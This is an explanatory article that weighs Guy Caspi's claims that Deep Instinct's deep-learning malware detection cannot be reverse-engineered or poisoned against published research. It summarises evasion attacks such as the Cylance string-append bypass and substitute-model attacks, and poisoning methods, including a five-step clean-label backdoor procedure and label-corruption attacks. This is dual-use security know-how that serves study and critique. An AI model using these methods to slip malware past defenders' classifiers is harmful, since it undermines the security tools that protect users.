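# Guy Caspi on adversarial machine learning and attacks on AI-based security tools

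## Who Guy Caspi is and what he has said about attacks on security AI

Guy Caspi is an Israeli technology executive who co-founded the security company Deep Instinct in 2015 with Eli David and Nadav Maman, and ran it until September 2022. The company sells software that uses deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks, to recognise malicious files and block them before they run. An attacker may disguise a malicious file so that such software classifies it as harmless, or may corrupt the examples from which the software learns. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Caspi spoke about the subject a few times between 2019 and 2022, mostly to argue that deep learning, and his own product in particular, withstands attacks that defeat other kinds of machine learning.

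### Career and commercial interest

In CIO Influence's *ITechnology Interview with Guy Caspi, Co-Founder and CEO at Deep Instinct*, Caspi says he served in an elite cyber team of the Israel Defense Forces, joined the telecommunications company Comverse, and held executive posts in product development and sales there and at its successor firms for a decade. He holds a master's degree from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. His biography in Deep Instinct's *Leadership Team* credits him with expertise in deep learning but mentions no research on adversarial machine learning. However, *Ishai Rosenberg*, an entry in the conference-talk database InfoconDB, describes Rosenberg as the manager of Deep Instinct's deep-learning group and a doctoral candidate working on adversarial deep learning.

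Sources differ on Caspi's role after September 2022. That month, Deep Instinct announced that Lane Bess, a former head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was taking over as chief executive and that Caspi was now board chair and chief product officer. The company's leadership page lists him as chairman, chief alliance officer and general manager of the Tel Aviv office, while its current description of itself, *Preemptive Data Security, Powered by Deep Learning*, calls him co-founder and chief product officer. Humantic AI's *Guy Caspi*, a profile on an aggregator site, gives May 2026 as the end of his last post at Deep Instinct. That may only be the month the site copied his details, since Stackforce's *Guy Caspi*, a similar profile from about the same time, lists his post as current.

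Caspi has a commercial interest in defending deep learning. Deep Instinct had raised about $300 million by September 2022, according to Calcalist's *Deep Instinct cuts staff amid strategic shifts*, on the promise that deep learning stops malware better than rival methods do. A chief executive in that position could hardly admit in public that attackers can fool deep learning as they fool everything else. In *Using A.I to repel hackers is complicated. But these tricks can help*, Vanian (2022) reported Caspi's disagreement with a critic of the technology and added that it "makes sense" because Caspi's company uses deep learning in its products. Caspi was open about his commitment to the technology, telling Vanian, "My religion is deep learning."

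### How a malware classifier works

Deep Instinct's product is a malware classifier, a program that scores a file and uses the score to label it malicious or benign. Its makers start with a large collection of files they have already labelled. The program represents each file by its features, which are measurable properties such as the text strings the file contains or the system functions it calls. Training adjusts the program's weights, the numbers it uses to compute a score, until the scores agree with the labels as often as possible. The trained classifier then scores files that nobody has labelled. The product blocks a file if its score reaches a threshold the vendor has chosen, and otherwise lets it run.

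A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. Deep Instinct promises a false-positive rate (the share of harmless files that the product wrongly flags) below 0.1%. In March 2022, at a conference that his company sponsored, Caspi said that Deep Instinct had more than 3,000 customers and scanned more than a billion files a day, according to Calcalist's *Guy Caspi* (2022). If nearly all of those files are harmless, a rate of 0.1% would mean about a million false alarms a day. A vendor therefore can't block everything that looks faintly suspicious, so an attacker only has to make malware look harmless enough to fall just under the threshold.

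For example, suppose a simple classifier adds 3 points if a file calls functions that encrypt other files, adds 2 if it hides part of its own code, and subtracts 2 if it contains menu text from ordinary office software, with a threshold of 4. Ransomware that encrypts files and hides its code scores 5, so the product blocks it. If its author pastes in some menu text, the score drops to 3 and the file runs, encrypting as well as before. Real classifiers use far more features and combine them in more complicated ways, so the right change is harder to find, but the attacker still has the same kind of task.

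### Where an attacker can intervene

The ransomware author in the toy case carried out an evasion attack by changing the input so that an already trained model misclassified it. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) describes methods ranging from misspelling words to get spam past a filter to using algorithms that exploit the gradients of a deep neural network. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would move the score most, so the attacker knows in which direction to search.

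A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the vendor is assembling its training data. The attacker tampers with that data so that the finished model makes the errors he wants. Schröer and colleagues give the example of a malware classifier that is trained on doctored variants of malware and then mistakes malicious files for legitimate software. A subtler aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except on files that contain a pattern the attacker has chosen.

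The difficulty of either attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about it, including its weights and features, and can calculate which changes will lower a score. In a black-box attack, he can only submit files and see the model's verdicts, but these can still help him plan an attack. Schröer and colleagues cite a case in which researchers queried a malware detector made by the antivirus company Kaspersky and used the answers to build an imitation of it, called a substitute model. They then used the substitute to develop malware to evade detection.

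Deep Instinct's own design affects who has access to its model. In *How Deep Learning Is Rewriting the Rules of Cybersecurity*, an interview on the website of Tanium, a business partner, Caspi explained that the whole neural network sits on every endpoint (each laptop or server that the product protects) and needs no connection to the cloud. He presented this as a speed advantage, which it probably is. It also means that anyone with a licensed machine has a copy of the model in some form and can presumably test files against it in private.

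### "Machine learning" and "deep learning" in Caspi's usage

Caspi distinguishes sharply between machine learning and deep learning, and most of what he has said about attacks depends on this distinction. By "machine learning" he means classifiers that use features chosen by human experts, a process called feature engineering. TechHQ's *Malware protection* makes the usual complaint that this process takes so long that the finished algorithm is typically based on a small fraction of the available data. A deep-learning classifier takes in the raw file and works out useful features for itself. Caspi was already promoting this idea in a 2016 security magazine article, which described feeding many millions of raw files, both malicious and legitimate, into the system. Other vendors have explored the same approach. Trend Micro's *Diving Into End-to-End Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* mentions research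 that plotted program files as greyscale images, so that similarities between malware families appeared as similar textures without an expert choosing what to measure.

Deep learning differs from other machine learning, but it is still a subset of it. Schröer and colleagues set out this hierarchy, with machine learning in turn a subset of AI, because people so often confuse the terms. Caspi's distinction can matter in a given case, since an attack on one set of hand-made features may not work against a network that reads raw bytes. But his product still falls within the scope of adversarial machine learning, because evasion needs only a trained model and an input that the attacker controls, and poisoning needs only training data.

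Deep learning still requires human labour, though Caspi has sometimes implied otherwise. He told Tanium that rival companies employ as many as 600 people to analyse malware and that he had "zero". About six months later he told Vanian that more than 25 full-time employees at Deep Instinct spent most of their time annotating data. The two statements are compatible, since labelling a file is different from analysing it. But the labels are still human guidance, and the network depends on their accuracy.

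In the CIO Influence interview, Caspi said that deep learning trains on "100% of raw data", against 2–5% for machine learning, but he cited no source for either number. The "100%" is hard to take literally. BigDATAwire (2018) reported that Deep Instinct had to bring its training files to similar sizes before the network could process them, and that a harmless sample might be 50 kilobytes and a malicious one 100 megabytes. That means padding the small files or shrinking the large ones by cutting or compressing them, which can lose information.

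### Maman's scheme and Caspi's wording

The company's terms for attacks on AI seem to come from Maman, its chief technology officer. In September 2019 he published a short article in Dark Reading, *Hackers & Artificial Intelligence*, that sorted attackers' uses of AI into three types. SC Media carried a slightly reworded version.

In what Maman called AI-based attacks, the malware itself contains AI. His example was DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration in which ransomware stayed encrypted until a face-recognition algorithm identified the intended victim. In AI-facilitated attacks, the malware contains no AI, and the AI runs elsewhere. For example, a program steals a mass of personal data and sends it to the attacker's server, where a language-processing algorithm picks out the credit card numbers. Adversarial attacks target the defender's AI. Maman defined them as the "use of malicious AI algorithms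 to subvert the functionality of benign AI algorithms" through reverse engineering. His example was the firm Skylight Cyber, which had recently tricked Cylance's AI-based antivirus product into accepting malicious files.

This definition is narrower than the one researchers use. Schröer and colleagues distinguish "adversarial AI", which exploits a model's weaknesses by any means, from "offensive AI", which uses AI as a weapon against any target. Maman's definition covers only the overlap, where one AI attacks another. It leaves out simpler attacks that don't use AI, such as a spammer misspelling a word to get past an AI filter.

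In the Tanium interview, a little over two years later, Caspi used nearly the same sentence in the singular, describing a "malicious AI algorithm to subvert the functionality of a benign AI algorithm". He also named reverse engineering as the method. Tanium condensed and edited the interview, so it is unclear whether he said these words or someone supplied them from company material. Either way, they are better read as Deep Instinct's standing position than as a new observation of his own.

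Caspi's version differs from Maman's in two ways. Maman wrote in 2019 that attackers' use of AI was mainly academic and that nobody had yet seen such attacks in the wild, whereas Caspi described adversarial attacks as something "we are seeing by bad actors", without naming a case. Maman also advised both machine-learning and deep-learning experts to study these techniques so they could build systems that resist them, while Caspi went straight on to exempt deep learning from the threat.

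### The remarks in date order

Four published pieces contain what Caspi has said about attacks on defensive AI.

- 15 September 2019: Deep Instinct's *Beating the Bullet* (2019), an essay on the company's website, concedes that AI security products are "not immune to being bypassed and attacked" and tells vendors to test their algorithms regularly against malicious ones. The company's page has no byline; the attribution to Caspi comes from the website of Blumberg Capital, one of its investors.
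- Late 2021: in the Tanium interview, which followed a partnership between the two companies that November, he described attacks by one AI on another and said that nobody can reverse-engineer deep learning.
- 10 May 2022: in Vanian's newsletter for Fortune, he answered objections from Zulfikar Ramzan, a former chief technology officer of the security firm RSA, and said that poisoning a model whose makers train it offline would be "mission impossible".
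- August 2022: in the CIO Influence interview, which he gave in the week of the Black Hat security conference in the United States, he said that his company's product had "proven to be immune" to adversarial attacks.

Of the four, only the Fortune piece includes a named critic's objections to his claims, and it is also where he conceded the most. Ramzan had argued that companies lack enough clean data to train neural networks, that hackers could poison the data, and that researchers often cannot explain how a deep-learning system reaches its conclusions. Caspi agreed that clean data is scarce but said companies could overcome this by paying enough people to label files. He also accepted that an insider might tamper with a model, a risk he thought companies could remove by giving access only to trusted employees. On explanation, he said that statistical methods give a decent if imperfect understanding,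 and he agreed with those who compare deep learning to drugs that work although scientists cannot always say how. The comparison is weaker in security than in medicine because an attacker, unlike a disease, can study the model to find inputs on which it fails.

His other public appearances add little on this subject. At the London conference in March 2022, he warned that attackers use AI too, but he did not discuss attacks on defenders' models. In September 2022, he spoke in New York about attacks by nation states, according to Calcalist's *There is cyber warfare happening everyday* (2022). Searches found no remarks by him from 2023 to 2026 on attacks against defensive AI.

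## The Cylance bypass and the claim that deep learning cannot be reverse-engineered

After describing attacks by one AI on another, Caspi told Tanium in late 2021, "You cannot reverse-engineer deep learning." He presented this as his company's biggest advantage against such attacks. Whether he was right depends on what "reverse-engineer" means.

An attacker might want to work out why a model calls one file malicious and another benign, build a copy that classifies files the same way, or just find inputs that fool it. Working out a deep network's logic is hard, as Caspi suggests, because a trained network is a mass of numbers that even its makers can explain only in part. But a malware author only needs a file that gets through, and researchers had published ways of finding such files years before Caspi spoke.

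### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a method for bypassing Cylance's antivirus product. Maman used this case as his example of an adversarial attack. In their post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, they said they would "reverse the model" of an AI product. They analysed how the product extracts features from a file, and found that its model relied heavily on text strings and had a strong bias in favour of one game. Appending a selected list of strings to a malicious file changed its score enough for the product to accept it, without any need to rewrite the malware itself.

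In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy and Zini report that their bypass worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's official warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure, from internal tests, as 50%. Even the lower figure is bad for a security product, because an attacker whose first file fails can try another. Ashkenazy said that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week.

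The warning identifies Cylance's model as a neural network. Deep Instinct might still class it as old technology, because Cylance's product extracted features before its network processed the file, and a Deep Instinct presentation on Speaker Deck distinguishes deep learning from "(Traditional) Machine Learning", as Caspi does. But the CERT Coordination Center called the model's over-reliance on specific details a common weakness of machine learning, and did not blame the failure on hand-made features. It also expected that Skylight's way of recovering features would work on other vendors' products, and that Cylance's model would remain open to attack even after a patch. Ashkenazy, who hadn't tested Deep Instinct's product, suspected that the same process could defeat it, "but probably not the exact same method".

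### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Skylight's strings solved a problem that Battista Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari had already put into mathematical form. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, write g(x) for the score that a classifier gives to a file x, and have the classifier flag the file if the score is 0 or more. The attacker starts with a malicious file x and looks for an altered version x′ that solves

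$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and d_max is the most he can change. He makes the score as low as possible, instead of stopping just under the threshold, because the vendor could catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly. If the file is malware, it must also still work after the changes. Biggio and colleagues studied PDF files, where removing an object can corrupt the document but inserting one is easy, so they let the attacker only add features.

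Suppose a classifier flags any file that scores 0 or higher. A malicious file scores +5, and each benign-looking feature the attacker adds lowers the score by 0.5. He needs eleven additions to get the file through, because ten only bring the score to 0. If he can make only eight, the score stops at +1 and the attack fails. Knowledge of the model helps because real features have unequal weights. If some additions lower the score by 1 and others by 0.1, an attacker who uses the gradient to identify the stronger ones needs six, while one who happens to pick only weak ones needs 51.

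Biggio and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, using counts of about 100 keywords as features. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as in the toy case, missed almost every malicious file once the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who couldn't see the model's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute model on only 100 files.

Their neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. The score barely changed far from the threshold, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. When the researchers also made the search favor files that resembled known harmless ones, far more files got through. The networks had resisted only because the search got stuck, and this small change removed most of the protection. These networks had a single hidden layer, so they were not deep, but the result shows that a failed attack does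 not prove a detector is secure. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this line of work with first showing that attackers could evade non-linear malware detectors, contrary to an earlier report.

### Copying a model from its answers

Biggio's attacker needed a supply of real files like the ones the vendor had used. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who starts with only a small set of inputs and sees only the label that the target gives to each. He trains a substitute model on those labels, then uses it to generate new inputs in the directions where its output changes most, because labels for those inputs reveal the most about the target's decision boundary. He has the target label the new inputs, retrains the substitute, and repeats the process a few times. Finally, he carries out a white-box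 attack on the substitute and sends the resulting inputs to the target.

The last step relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues tried their method on a deep network hosted by MetaMind and on models hosted by Amazon and Google. The MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs, the Amazon model 96.19% and the Google model 88.94%. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports that the attackers needed labels for only 800 inputs for the Amazon and Google models.

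The attacker did not need to know the target's design, since the number, type and size of the substitute's layers made little difference. Defences that make a model's gradients harder to use did not stop the attack either, because the attacker takes gradients from the substitute, which has no such defences. Both findings bear on Caspi's claim, because they show that an opaque model can still be copied well enough to attack. However, the running example in this work is image recognition, and altering an image does not break it the way carelessly altering a program does.

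### Attacks on deep malware classifiers

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) applied the attack to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They trained their own neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 possible features. The attacker had complete knowledge of the network but could add at most 20 features to an app, and only in its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. The app's code therefore stayed the same. Most of the networks then missed about 60–80% of the malware they had previously caught, though the full range was 35% to 84%, depending on the network's design and training. The researchers found no clear rule for which designs resisted the attack better.

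Deep Instinct could object that these networks, like Cylance's, worked from a prepared list of features. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, including Biggio, 2018) describes an attack on MalConv, a deep network that reads a program's raw bytes, which is the approach Caspi promotes. The researchers took 200 malicious Windows files and added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each, less than 1% of what the network reads. When they used the gradient to choose the bytes, 60% of the files got past the network, while random bytes had very little effect. They concluded that a network does not learn by itself which parts of a file an attacker will find hard to change. They trained on fewer files than MalConv's creators had and shortened the input, and they acknowledged that both may have made evasion easier. However, they added bytes only at the end of each file, where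 changes influence this network least.

While at Ben-Gurion University, Ishai Rosenberg, who later headed Deep Instinct's deep-learning group, worked on an attack against another kind of deep model. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) targeted classifiers that read the sequence of system functions a running program calls. Several of these were recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The attacker began with 70 recorded programs, expanded them to 2,240 synthetic and real examples, and trained a substitute model on the target's outputs. The attacker then inserted calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file, until the target changed its classification.

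The attack succeeded on 100% of the malware that a simple recurrent network had detected and 99.99% of what an LSTM, a more complex recurrent network, had detected. It succeeded only around 70% of the time against three older methods, but over 99% of the time against a fourth, the random forest. The researchers attribute the lower rates to their substitute model, which was a recurrent network and so imitated the older models less well. The results therefore don't show that deep learning is generally weaker, but they don't support the idea that it is safer either. An automatic check found that all 18,000 altered programs still behaved as before, and a modified copy of the WannaCry ransomware still encrypted files while the classifier labeled it benign.

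These classifiers wrongly flagged 0.5–1% of harmless programs. Deep Instinct promises a lower rate, but Rosenberg and colleagues argue that a vendor who wants fewer false alarms has to let more suspicious files pass, which makes evasion easier.

A year later, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that fooled the target model without reading it or copying it into a substitute. The attacker changed the malware and queried the target again. This succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker could see the target's score, and 88% of the time when only the verdict was visible.

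More recent papers report similar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes attacks that transferred to a classifier Google uses in production and got past Gmail's malware pipeline. The classifier identifies a file's type so that the pipeline can send it to the right detector. By fooling the classifier, the attackers avoided having to fool the detector. The target in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) was an ensemble, a group of models that vote. It had no gradient to exploit, so the researchers trained a copy that had one. Adding 20 system functions to the list that a program declares it will use cut the share of malware detected from 87.5% to 30%. The experiment used only 3,799 files and did not test deep learning, but it is another case of attackers using a copy to develop an attack.

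### Deep Instinct's own research

Deep Instinct's own staff, including co-founder Eli David, had published an attack of this kind more than a year before Caspi's interview, in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020). The attack uses explainability algorithms, which rank a file's features by how much each contributed to the classifier's verdict. The attacker runs these on his own classifier to find which features of his malware matter most, then changes by hand the ones he can alter safely. This works against an unknown target because classifiers trained on different data and feature sets still tend to rely on similar features.

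The paper warns that making a classifier easier to interpret may also make it easier to attack. This is the closest the company's research comes to supporting Caspi, since it implies that an opaque model has some advantage. The advantage is limited, though, because the attacker in the paper interprets his own model and relies on its resemblance to the target, so he never has to interpret the target itself.

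Meir and Rosenberg presented *Bypassing NGAV for Fun and Profit* at Black Hat Europe in December 2020. Their abstract describes a way to "reverse engineer" a next-generation antivirus model "without reversing the product", which is almost exactly what Caspi later said was impossible. They developed the attack on Ember, a public classifier, then used it against several commercial products they declined to name. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection*, Rosenberg calls the weakness "a generic problem from machine learning" and Meir says there is "no silver bullet" against it.

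Ember's model uses decision trees, so the talk alone does not show that the same trick works on deep learning. But Rosenberg had already attacked deep networks at the university, and in 2021, the year of Caspi's interview, he received his doctorate for a thesis titled *Adversarial Machine Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in the Cyber Security Domain*. Someone at Deep Instinct very likely knew that Caspi's claim was too strong. Caspi may have meant only that nobody can read a network's logic, which is true but does not answer the threat he had just described.

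### A copy on every endpoint

Attacks that rely on repeated queries are easier to hinder when the model runs in the cloud. Rosenberg and colleagues noted in 2018 that a cloud service may charge for each query and may stop answering someone who sends suspiciously many. But Deep Instinct's network runs on the endpoint, so an attacker can presumably disconnect a licensed machine and test as many variants as he likes without the company knowing.

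In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a Black Hat presentation, Klein (2015) considered nearly the same situation, in which an attacker has a copy of the security software but cannot reverse-engineer it. Klein concluded that a persistent enough attacker can still get past it. The attacker tests variants in his own lab until one passes, confident that the model hasn't changed in the meantime and that all his targets run the same one. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of model, so it applies equally to deep learning.

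A local copy may also make a white-box attack possible. The machine needs the network's weights to compute a score, so they must be in its memory in some usable form during the computation, even if the vendor encrypts the stored file. Extracting them could take a skilled attacker a long time, but the attacker could then calculate gradients without understanding what any part of the network does.

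Restricting who can obtain the software probably protects it more than using deep learning does. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Skylight chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, and that the team had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain.

### The case for Caspi's claim

Caspi's claim still has some merit. Skylight's bypass began with features that people could recognise, and according to the CERT Coordination Center, Cylance had made some uncommon design choices so that its model could favour known good software. A network that reads raw bytes need not have a list of strings or a favoured game for an attacker to discover, so the first successful bypass might take more work.

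The evidence against deep learning also comes mostly from research models. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* notes that most of the recent literature had focused on open networks such as MalConv. Rosenberg's group built its own targets in 2017 because it could find no open-source or trial versions of the commercial products it wanted to test. None of the studies above reports a result against Deep Instinct's classifier, which may well be more robust than a model that academics trained on a few thousand files. That would be a good defence of the product, but an open research model is still a fair counterexample to a claim about deep learning in general.

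Malware is also harder to alter than an image. Rosenberg and colleagues explained in 2020 that changing one byte of a program's code can crash it, and that features depend on one another, so adding text to a file also shifts statistical measures of its contents. This limits the changes attackers can make, but the Android, raw-byte and recurrent-network attacks succeeded even though they only added material.

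Finally, criminals may not bother with these methods. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues drew on industry and academic experience in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) and could not identify an attacker who had used gradients in the real world. For software that monitors network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives some reasons, including that outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and have no ready way to query it. Those reasons are much weaker for a product that customers install on their own machines. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker can also do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

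The absence of gradient attacks in the wild suggests that criminals have had easier options. That is some comfort to Deep Instinct's customers, but it does not mean deep learning is hard to fool. The absence of such attacks is also hard to reconcile with Caspi's warning that bad actors were already using AI to attack defenders' AI.

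## The claim that poisoning an offline-trained model is impossible

Unlike evasion, poisoning makes the vendor build a weakness into its own product and ship it to customers. In May 2022, Caspi told Fortune that poisoning would be "mission impossible" against companies that train their models offline.

### The exchange in Fortune

Poisoning was one of three objections Ramzan had put to Vanian a few months earlier, along with the scarcity of clean data and the opacity of neural networks. Caspi answered that most companies developing deep learning train it in their own data centres, without an internet connection, so "you can't break into the deep learning model". He thought companies could rule out the remaining risk, tampering by an insider, by giving access only to trusted employees.

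Caspi's answer on insiders is weak because the employees best placed to sabotage a model are the ones the company trusts. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could do it but doesn't eliminate the risk.

Caspi's comparison of deep learning to drugs that work for unknown reasons is especially weak when applied to poisoning. Doctors trust an unexplained drug because it did well in trials. A model with a backdoor would also do well in tests, since it behaves normally on every file that lacks the attacker's pattern. Even an excellent detection record would therefore be little evidence of whether Deep Instinct's model has a backdoor.

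### What offline training protects

Keeping the training machines off the internet makes it hard for an intruder on the office network to change the model's weights, relabel the stored files or edit the training code. Caspi's answer is therefore reasonable against the threat Vanian describes discussing with him, in which hackers infiltrate a company's network and introduce data.

But the training files have to come from outside, and criminals wrote most of the malicious ones. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov accepted Caspi's premise ten years earlier, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They wrote that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database, but may be able to supply new training data, because online repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that invite attacks) collect malware for training.

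"Offline" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, where an offline model is trained on a fixed dataset and an online model is updated continuously as data arrives. Being offline in this sense doesn't rule out poisoning either. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists as possible targets both online classifiers and those that their makers retrain on data collected during use. Vendors of malware detectors have to retrain them from time to time because malware changes.

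### How training files reach a vendor

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) describes a typical supply chain for training data. Anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, which runs a pool of antivirus engines on it and records their verdicts as labels. Security companies acquire these labelled files and may add a smaller set they have vetted themselves. They rely on the platforms because good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and because harmless software is too varied for one company to easily collect enough of it alone.

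The best-known platform is VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 engines. Dataset builders usually label a file malicious if at least a set number of engines flag it. For EMBER, a public collection of Windows files that many researchers use, that number was 40.

Caspi told neither Tanium nor Vanian where Deep Instinct gets its files, but judging by his own numbers, its staff probably could not label them all by hand. He told Tanium that half a million new pieces of malware can appear in a day, and that the human work needed to deal with them is "almost mission impossible". Deep Instinct employed roughly 25 annotators, so each would have to label 20,000 files a day, spending less than a second and a half on each file in an eight-hour day. Deep Instinct may train on only a fraction of new malware, and its annotators may check only doubtful cases, but most labels probably still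 come from automated systems, either its own or other companies'. That would also fit Caspi's claim to employ no malware analysts. An attacker would then have to fool those systems, but would not need to enter the data centre.

### Choosing a poison point

Biggio and colleagues worked out how an attacker can choose a training example that does as much damage as possible. Their target was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as it can. The attacker adds one example, x_c, with a fixed label, y_c, to the training data D_tr, and solves

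$$\max_{x_c} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, f^{\star}) \quad \text{where} \quad f^{\star} = \arg\min_{f} \; T(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\}, f)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the model f* that minimises the training objective T on the data, including the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the x_c that maximises the resulting model's errors, L, on a separate set of examples, D_val. He simulates the training on his own computer before the vendor does it for real, and neither step needs an internet connection.

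A simpler classifier shows the effect. Suppose three harmless files score 1, 2 and 3 on some feature, three malicious ones score 7, 8 and 9, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 5. The attacker adds one file that scores 22 and is labeled harmless. The harmless average rises from 2 to 7, the boundary moves to 7.5, and the malicious file that scores 7 now passes as harmless. A score of 22 would look odd to anyone who checked, so a careful attacker would want a less conspicuous file.

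To poison a support vector machine, the attacker copies an example from the class he is attacking and gives the copy the wrong label. He calculates which small change to it would raise the error most, makes that change, updates the model and repeats until the error barely rises. Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a randomly mislabelled one did.

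The model was small and trained on very few images, and the attacker knew all of its training data. He also controlled the label of his poison point, an assumption the researchers called an important practical limitation. A malware author can upload any file, but its label comes from antivirus engines.

### A backdoor without control of the labels

Severi and colleagues found a way around that limitation. In their clean-label attack, the attacker poisons the data with harmless files, which the engines label correctly.

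1. The attacker trains his own classifier or obtains one, and applies SHAP, an explanation method that calculates how far each feature of a file pushed the verdict towards malicious or benign.
2. He uses the results to choose a trigger, a combination of features and values that will have a strong influence on the model.
3. He edits harmless programs so that they contain the trigger, and uploads them to a platform. The engines call them benign.
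4. The vendor acquires the files and trains on them, and its model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software.
5. The attacker puts the same trigger into his malware.

Caspi had cited statistical explanation methods as reassurance about opaque models. Vanian doesn't name them, but SHAP is a method of this kind, and here the attacker uses it to choose where to put the backdoor.

The researchers ran most of their tests on EMBER, which has 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features. They attacked LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, and EmberNN, a neural network with four layers. They also attacked classifiers for PDFs and Android apps. In every case they counted only malware that the clean model had caught, so detection started at 100%.

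| Target | What the attacker could change | Poisoned share of training data | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, Windows files | any 8 features | 1% | under 3% |
| EmberNN, Windows files | any 32 features | 1% | about 5% |
| LightGBM, Windows files | 17 features a tool can safely edit | 1% | 56–83% |
| EmberNN, Windows files | 17 features a tool can safely edit | 1% | 41–85% |
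| Random forest, PDFs | 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Linear classifier, Android apps | 30 features | 2% | 43% |

When the attacker could choose any features for the trigger, poisoning just 0.25% of the training data (1,500 files) made LightGBM miss more than half of the malware carrying the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

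The attack is much weaker in the rows with 17 features, which are more realistic. Most features in EMBER are hard to set to a chosen value in a real program, and changing others has side effects. Only 61–66% of the malware still worked after the researchers inserted the trigger. When the attacker also had to design the trigger on a different model from the target, the two Windows classifiers still caught about 55% of triggered malware. Missing nearly half the files it used to catch is a serious failure for a detector, but the attack doesn't reliably get malware past it.

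Poisoned files were easier to detect when the trigger was more damaging. The most damaging triggers combined values that rarely occur together, and an anomaly detector called an isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with 11,000–15,000 harmless ones. The defender had to restrict the search to the 32 most important features to get this result. A stealthier trigger used values that occur together in real harmless software, and the same detector found only about 200 of the 6,000 files. However, with this trigger, the poisoned model still detected 83–85% of the malware in the realistic tests.

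Caspi's one good objection is that the attacker must know which features the model uses, and Deep Instinct's network learns its own from raw files. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and did not test a network that learns from raw bytes.

### Corrupting the labels instead

An attacker can poison a model by corrupting its training labels. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) took harmless Android apps and hid a small, well-known malicious file in a folder that common feature extractors ignore. One of these files was only 22 bytes long. Antivirus engines recognised the file and flagged the app, so a classifier later trained on the app received only harmless features with a malicious label. In a dataset of 40,000 apps, poisoning 0.015% of the training data, about six files, was enough to make a classifier reject a chosen harmless app.

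*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Windows and to the opposite error, malware that passes as harmless. The attacker overwrites part of a malicious file, scans it with an antivirus engine, and narrows the search to the few bytes that the engine's signature depends on. This takes about 19 queries per byte. Changing those bytes turns the engine's verdict to benign, but the file looks almost the same to a neural network. The attacker submits many slightly different copies, the network learns to classify such files as harmless, and the original, unaltered malware then gets past it.

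The researchers trained eight detectors on labels from 13 commercial and open-source engines, and designed the attack without using any knowledge of the detectors. With 100 poisoned files for each of 60 targets, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average. Two of the eight, MalConv and its successor, were raw-byte networks, and they misclassified 88% and 87%. So learning features from raw data, which might have protected Deep Instinct from the attack by Severi and colleagues, gives little protection against this one. The best of six existing defences only reduced the average to 82%.

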